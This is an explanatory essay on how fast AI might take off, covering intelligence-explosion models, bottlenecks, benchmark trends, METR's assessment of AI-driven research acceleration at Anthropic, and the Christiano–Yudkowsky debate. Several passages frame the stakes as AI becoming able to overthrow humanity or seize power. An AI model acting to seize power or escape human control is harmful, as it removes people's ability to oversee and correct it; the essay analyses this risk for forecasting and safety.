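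The result depends on whether the fast sector's output can replace what the rest of the economy produces. AI that could do most jobs would have an enormous market, because wages make up a large part of all spending. But if AI only produced more text or software, people would soon have enough of it.

### How many AI researchers a laboratory could run

AI research is a small sector in which AI could replace human work unusually early. In 2023 Tom Davidson explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence why this could make progress extremely fast without breaking its smooth trend. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a laboratory that has just trained one can run a huge number of copies. He illustrated this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model:

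1. An outside estimate put the training of GPT-4 at about 3 × 10^25 calculations.
2. If training took four months, OpenAI's computers performed about 3 × 10^18 calculations a second.
3. GPT-4 needs about 10^12 calculations to produce a token, which is a short piece of text. The same computers could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second.
4. At ten tokens a second for each task, they could work on about 300,000 tasks at once.

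Davidson then assumed that each new generation of model would be ten times as large and learn from ten times as much data. Each generation would therefore take a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so the compute used for training could run ten times as many tasks at once. Two generations later, a laboratory could run tens of millions of copies. If each copy were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, a research staff of a few hundred would become about 100,000 times as large.

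His best guess was that AI would then need less than a year to go from expert level at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity easily. He expected weaker AI to speed up research before that point, so the workforce would not grow 100,000-fold overnight. He also pointed out that laboratories could choose not to use AI in this way.

More recent estimates of the possible workforce are similar. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that one leading developer's computers could already support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. This assumes expert-level AI that costs about as much to run as today's systems. No such AI exists yet. GPT-6, for instance, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

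The number of copies can greatly exaggerate the amount of useful research. The first AI to match human experts might have to work for thousands of seconds to achieve what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, and some work has to be done in order. Models represent this by raising the size of the workforce to a power, λ, between 0 and 1. A workforce 100,000 times as large then speeds up research by a factor of:

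- about 3,200 if λ is 0.7, the standard setting in Davidson's main model;
- 100 if λ is 0.4;
- about 3 if λ is 0.1.

Economists have estimated λ only for human researchers. It could be higher for AI systems, which can share results instantly and could use the same computing power to think faster instead of running more copies. Davidson notes that the computing power needed to run ten million AIs at human speed could instead run 100,000 at a hundred times that speed.

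His main model combines this feedback with investment, better chips and better software. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, meaning the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought that AI able to do all jobs would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, most likely around ten thousand times. He expected the largest training runs to grow about tenfold a year for a while. At that pace, a ten-thousandfold gap would take four years to close even without AI's help. With AI's help, his central estimate was about three years, followed by one to twelve months before AI far surpassed people at nearly everything.

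If the gap were a factor of ten, the same pace would close it in one year, and a billionfold gap would take nine. The size of the gap therefore affects the length of takeoff at least as much as the feedback does. Davidson based his guess about the gap on loose comparisons, such as the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 or between the brains of more and less able people, so his three-year estimate is very uncertain.

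### Do research gains outrun rising difficulty?

A much larger workforce speeds up research once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add more to research than the next improvement costs. Economists write this as:

growth rate of software = c · R^λ / S^β

Here R is research effort, S is the level of software, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), which is the general formula for hyperbolic growth with B = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same condition as r = λ/β > 1.

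Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the condition with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the formula reaches infinity after eight months. The boundary between these cases is r = 1, where the number of papers needed doubles each time and every doubling takes two months.

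In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes one month, the results are:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3.3 months | About 45 times as good |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | About 4,100 times as good |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 days | Infinite after 9 months |
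| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 8 days | Infinite after 3.6 months |

In the first row, progress slows down from the start, yet software still becomes about 45 times as good in a year because the first doubling is assumed to take one month. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months with human researchers, and that a very large number of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, r = 0.7 would give only a little over a threefold gain in the first year.

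Forethought estimated r by comparing past improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers. The estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI. The image recognition estimate is probably the most relevant, but its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities, Forethought put r at roughly 1 to 4.

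More recent estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues take from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take around five weeks.

### Computers, experiments and training time

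These estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from running more and larger experiments. Assuming a fixed stock of computers, Forethought lowers its range for r to about 0.5 to 2. That range includes both acceleration and slowdown, so the most careful version of the argument doesn't settle which would happen.

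How much a fixed stock of computers limits progress depends on how large useful experiments must be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments.

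Training is another delay, because a large run can take three months or more. If that never changed, a laboratory could train at most about four generations a year in sequence. Progress would be slower and less smooth, since improvements discovered during a run would have to wait for the next one and arrive together. Laboratories could respond by improving existing models between runs or by shortening the runs. In Forethought's example, a laboratory could use a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency to cut runs to a third of their length and make each one ten times more effective. If every run were 20% shorter than the last, starting from three months, even an endless series of runs would fit into 15 months. It is unknown whether such short runs could keep producing much better models.

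According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers still have to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when feedback through the wider economy is included. They also have to estimate the return to research when people, computers and data stop growing in their usual proportions. Full automation would change those proportions more than anything in the historical data, so longer records of past progress would help only partly.

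### When some tasks stay slow

Economists have a standard way to describe how far slow tasks hold back fast ones:

output = (a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the amount of work on tasks that AI can do, Z is the amount on all other tasks, and both start at 1. The weight a is the initial importance of the automated tasks. If ρ is 1, the two kinds of work can replace each other completely. If it is negative, each needs the other, and output has a ceiling however large X becomes. The ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level, is:

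| ρ | Other tasks have a weight of 50% | Other tasks have a weight of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 100,000 |

Davidson set ρ to −0.5, based on what he considered the most similar cases in economics. With that value, unlimited AI labour on half of the work raises output only fourfold. Automating most of the rest raises the limit to a hundredfold. A modest change in ρ matters even more, and nobody has measured ρ for a workforce of millions of AI researchers.

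Ceilings probably differ a lot between fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. In the ρ = −1 row, these ceilings would correspond to a weight on physical work of about 7% for the first pair of fields and 25–33% for the second. AI research is mostly computer science, so it could accelerate long before medicine did.

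A ceiling also rises if AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, cause an explosion despite bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. In Davidson's earlier model, extreme settings for duplication or bottlenecks prevent the explosion, while most other changes only affect when it happens.

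### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

When AI learns a job step by step, the last few steps speed up the work most. Suppose a job has 100 steps of equal length, AI learns one more each month, and the steps it knows take no time. After 50 months, a person with AI works twice as fast. After 98 months they work 50 times as fast, and after 99 months 100 times as fast. When AI learns the last step, human time no longer limits the work. Steady progress in AI therefore raises output slowly at first and very quickly at the end.

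Reliability can create a similar threshold. If AI performs each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets through 20 steps without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. At 99% the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Somewhere in that range, a manager can stop checking every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that AI can sometimes complete in unbroken chains, and finds that productivity gains are not proportional to improvements in AI.

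For now, the remaining human steps hold back much of the gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines AI coding tools at 718 firms, using records of 300 million work events. The tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised software output. With AI agents, people spent longer reviewing code, left more comments and sent back a larger share of it. This is good evidence that human review is a bottleneck. Reliable automated review could therefore release a backlog of gains that better code-writing had failed to deliver.

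Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show how steady improvement in AI could have a sudden effect on employment. Their model separates competence (skill at individual tasks) from coordination (how well workers function together as a firm grows). In one example, six people are good at coding and six at writing. Each person working alone is held back by their weaker skill, but balanced teams of six produce about 13.8 units per worker. An AI that is moderately good at both tasks can do better than any of these people working alone and still do worse than the teams.

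The researchers then hold the AI's task skills fixed and improve its coordination. Each copy of the AI costs the same as the lowest wage people will accept. By their formula, firms made up only of AI produce about 12.2 units per copy when coordination is 0.80, 13.7 at 0.85 and 15.6 at 0.90. At roughly 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs, even though nothing unusual happens to the AI at that point.

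In another example, people and AI already work in the same firm. As the AI's task skills improve from 3 to 3.4, employment of specialists falls gradually from 4.58 to zero. So whether the change is sudden depends partly on whether AI replaces people inside firms or competes with firms made up of people.

Imas and colleagues say that these are illustrations, not forecasts. The drop is vertical largely because the model assumes that all coders are equally good, all writers are equally good, and firms adjust immediately. If human firms' output per worker were spread evenly from 12.2 to 15.6, employment would fall steadily as AI coordination rose from 0.80 to 0.90. Contracts and customer loyalty would spread the losses further. The model also has no time scale, so even the version with a sudden drop cannot show whether AI would take a month or a decade to reach the threshold.

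### Why total output may be a late warning

If the largest effects come after the last bottlenecks disappear, economic statistics may give little warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued against using growth in gross domestic product (GDP) or world output to judge how close dangerous AI is. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, matters more. New AI abilities could cause both that loss and faster growth, but after different delays, and he sees no strong reason to expect the growth to come first.

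He gives several ways it could come second. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be a bargain for a political faction but far too expensive to replace office workers. Speeding up the whole economy requires new products, factories and supply chains, whereas persuading a government to ignore a problem does not. Rival countries might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. And if research sped up enough, better AI could arrive before businesses had put the previous generation to use, and growth could jump from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%.

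To quantify the last possibility, suppose AI abilities, on some measure, double every six months and take two years to affect output. Output then reflects AI that is only a sixteenth as capable as the newest systems. If the doubling time falls to three months, the gap becomes 256-fold, and output statistics become a much worse guide to what AI can do even though the delay hasn't changed.

Kokotajlo's historical example is weaker. He points out that European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before world output had clearly left its old trend. A critic replied that the acceleration was already visible in some countries. Britain's population, for example, grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his case less than he had thought. The exchange still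 suggests that a change can be visible in figures for the leading countries but not in world totals.

A stronger objection is that AI would probably become useful for many other things before it could seize power. Christiano thinks AI could easily add trillions of dollars of value before it becomes superintelligent. He also expects people and AI to produce more together than separately for some time, so some of the economic effects would come earlier. Kokotajlo's argument shows only that growth could be a late sign.

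Narrower measures should react sooner than world output. Kokotajlo agreed that the share prices of AI companies would be a better sign, though still imperfect. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. In one version of his model, AI that only matches the average person lowers specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 while everybody keeps their job. Neither share prices nor wages would reveal a system that a laboratory uses only for its own research, so warning of that would require measuring AI itself.

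## Measurements of AI progress: steady trend, acceleration or jumps

AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct one to track it. On the two best-known scales, AI began to improve markedly faster in 2024, and at least one leading company seems to have sped up again since late 2025. No model has been close to ten years ahead of trend. The choice of scale heavily affects how abrupt the changes look. AI also still does worse in ordinary work than its test scores suggest.

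### Two yardsticks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models. Each is informative only for a while, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group, explains the method for a companion index of mathematics tests in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026):

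chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model one unit better is right 73% of the time. Estimating abilities and difficulties together allows comparison of models that took different tests. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

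The other measure is based on how long tasks take people. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and three hours for GPT-5. A three-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. A model that fails half the time may also still need constant checking.

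In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so even a steady trend on this measure means fast change.

### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML. It tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, used it to predict the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This is stricter than asking which curve fits best, since a flexible curve will follow past data closely even if it is useless for prediction.

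On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted progress less accurately than accelerating curves did. Two separate lines gave the best predictions overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it cannot show what shape the acceleration took.

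WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

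A simpler analysis by Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

### Where the models of late 2026 stand

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's models from 2026, scored 166 on the index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Extending both of Epoch AI's rates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 gives a rough comparison:

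| | Index score, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| At the old rate of 8 points a year | 148 |
| At the newer rate of 15 points a year | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

GPT-6 Astra was therefore more than two years ahead of the old trend but within about two months of the newer one. These public scores give little sign of a second acceleration. The comparison is approximate, partly because Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks to the index.

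METR's time horizon became hard to measure precisely in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, at about five hours. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.5's successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the test's tasks. Long tasks are also scarce and expensive to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

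METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that ability on tasks with checkable answers was still growing exponentially, and puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months. That figure is plausible for recent models, though much shorter than the average since 2019. The models did worse on work that required judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

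### A jump, a bend or a curve?

The clearest candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses its score on Anthropic's own version of the index. If eight months of progress took only two, the model was about six months ahead of trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required.

The jump may also have been temporary. Mythos Preview was apparently larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so extra computing power could explain part of the gain, and progress might return to a slower rate with later models. Anthropic may also tune its models more to its internal benchmarks than to outside ones, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

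In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding models that Anthropic had used internally but not released made the trend itself look steeper. Whether the same history looks like a jump or an acceleration can therefore depend on a few unpublished data points.

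How long a model stays in first place is a rough check on jumps. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) that GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after March 2023 and that no later model had led for much more than three months. If its competitors were keeping to the trend, GPT-4 was about a year ahead of it. Later models may have been leaps at least as large, because an eight-point lead lasts a year when the field gains eight points a year but only about six months when it gains fifteen.

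All of these comparisons assume that each point on the scale represents the same amount of ability. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no AI measure has this property. Temperature has it, since one degree is the same difference anywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A gain from 5 to 10 hours on METR's horizon equals a gain from 5 to 10 minutes if one counts doublings, but is sixty times as large if one counts minutes. With a free choice of scale, one could make any rising curve straight.

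This is a serious objection to precise claims about acceleration. It cannot fully explain the 2024 acceleration, because measures built in different ways showed faster progress at around the same time, though they overlap in subject matter and so are not fully independent. The choice of scale also does not affect the date on which a model first did a particular task.

The horizon also depends on how it is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses defining it as the task length at which people and AI are equally likely to succeed. This can give absurdly large figures, like the one in the title. But if well-paid people did about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 36 minutes. That assumption moved the estimated date of human-level performance much less, from early to late 2026.

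### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about scale a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models failed almost completely and larger ones could suddenly do. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results.

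Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, progress became much smoother. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks just by scoring them more harshly.

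Scoring methods do not seem to explain every abrupt improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level. Their performance then improved, and this pattern appeared even with scores that gave partial credit.

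Even where partial-credit scores show smooth progress, the all-or-nothing score may matter more, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The partial-credit score gives useful warning only if somebody thinks to measure it beforehand and knows roughly what level will matter.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Research feedback is the mechanism most likely to turn steady progress into a rapid acceleration, and researchers have begun to measure it directly. METR had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

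| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower figure for all developers fits the public scores, which stayed close to the trend that began in 2024. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

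The cause is less certain than the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, progress without that contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

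Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

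Other measurements of the speed-up are weaker. In METR's trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. By early 2026 the tools probably saved time, but METR (2026) considered its evidence for this weak because some programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

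Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, which is a narrower part of research. A model or a human expert proposed experiments on one of eight open-ended AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried them out in every case. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

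The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, though the later doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

Yet the same experiments show no acceleration in the quality of the final results. By that measure, models doubled their performance about every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be true because research often brings quick gains first and slower ones later, so a model that ends only slightly ahead of an expert may have reached the expert's final score much sooner. Reaching a given quality faster is not the same as doing better research, though it is still valuable to a laboratory with limited computing power.

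TasteVal also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the job. The researchers chose the problems in advance, and a clear score showed how well each attempt was going. In 540 final submissions, a classifier found many combinations and modifications of known methods but no new invention. None of the experts' submissions counted as an invention either, so this result does not distinguish the models from the experts. Fable 5.1 was worse than the strongest experts at telling real improvements from random variation, because it rarely repeated an experiment.

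### Test scores and ordinary work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on the Epoch index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

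Programming benchmarks also exaggerate AI's abilities. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code fixes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. AI also finds it harder to judge research ideas than to carry them out. Anthropic found that when Claude Fable 5 compared pairs of proposals for safety research, it agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Other human researchers agreed 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

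These results show that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is, but not necessarily how fast it is improving. If real work always lagged behind tests by the same number of months, both would improve at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by hiding the scoring rule on four of their problems. Efficiency fell by about half for a newer model and by slightly more for an older one, so there was no sign of slower progress on messier work. This is weak evidence, however, because the test covered only two models and four problems.

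Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is growing between the horizons forecasters extrapolate from index scores and those AI achieves in practice. He compared the extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, that is a lag of 20 or 21 months. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, and if that continued, the lag would keep lengthening. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI, so the internal figures depend on their habits as well as on the models.

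The Remote Labor Index supports the opposite view. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design work, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a 16-fold rise in about thirteen months, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. However, each project is scored only as a pass or a fail, so steady improvement could produce a steep rise in the score if many projects reached the passing standard at about the same time.

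Revenue is another measure of usefulness, because customers rarely keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased, which can happen even if neither company's growth speeds up.

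### Abilities that a smooth index hides

One ability can go from useless to excellent while an index of many benchmarks stays on trend, as with the hundred workshops. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, QbitAI reported. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch index rose from 150 to 166, close to the usual pace.

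On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI. Nothing in the overall index suggested that these results would come that autumn. Lee's separate mathematics score for GPT-6 Astra was 170, only four points above its overall score. A proof either works or fails, so a modest gain in ability can bring a whole class of open problems within reach, much as a gain in range let aeroplanes cross the Atlantic.

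Computer security changed abruptly too. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious ones. Epoch AI found that this was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release.

Other abilities have barely improved. Epoch AI also had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they would learn from their mistakes, and by July 2026 it had found little evidence that they did. A worker who never learned on the job would be of limited use in many occupations, however well they did in exams. If a developer solved this problem, what AI can do might change suddenly, while an average over dozens of other tests might hardly change.

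## Expert argument and forecasts about AI

Forecasters can use benchmarks to measure how fast AI has improved, but not to predict what will happen once AI does most of the research that improves it, so they also argue from what they know about investment, invention and evolution. Christiano and Yudkowsky have set out the two best-known positions. Both expect superintelligent AI to transform the world and fear it could end very badly. They disagree mainly about what will happen beforehand.

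### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay starts from the premise that a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI will probably exist first and will already have large effects. He reasoned that valuable abilities attract many people, so somebody will usually build the worse version as soon as it is worth the cost. He gave the example of a company that could raise a billion dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, somebody would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, for six months of enormous profits.

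He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Systems that are mediocre at this work will speed up research before any system is great at it. In the 2021 exchange he imagined AI making the whole field move twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, the series would reach its limit a year after the first doubling (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months), so a takeoff without jumps could still be over very quickly.

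Christiano accepts that large jumps happen, mostly where few people have been trying. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Christiano thought it had jumped ahead because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress. Once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, large, cheap gains should be rare. AI Impacts' survey gives this some support, since jumps seemed more likely on measures few people had been trying to improve.

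He also described circumstances that would make a sudden takeoff more likely. One was a jump in total research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. Another was that people might be unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day start using it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that the decisive AI would have precursors but denied that they must have large effects, because an invention can be nearly worthless until its last part is in place. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers also didn't first build an aeroplane that flew a little more slowly.

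He gave nuclear chain reactions as an example of a small difference with huge effects. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, below which its gains fade and above which they compound.

The comparison is sound, but its implications for AI depend on how long a generation lasts. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a generation of AI models has usually taken months. AI research could therefore cross a similar threshold and still speed up slowly at first, unless the feedback kept getting stronger.

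Yudkowsky also doubted that trends would give much warning, because people often learn which quantity to plot only afterwards. When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of results on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the computing power measure would be worth tracking but might have little to do with anything important.

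Christiano conceded part of Yudkowsky's objection. He said the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not caused much of a jump on the graphs he knew, partly because researchers had not yet started testing the tasks where it helped most. Epoch AI and METR have since built more general measures of ability, which weakens the objection, but these measures still cover only the tasks that their designers thought to include.

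Key insights can also go unnoticed even when many people work in a field. Yudkowsky calls these "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could find out but that few yet know. He reads Christiano's argument as requiring that the path to powerful AI contain no secrets. Otherwise one group could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of that size and with that much computing power was trying to build such a system. Christiano replied that by the time powerful AI was near, investment would be too large and too widespread to leave such gaps.

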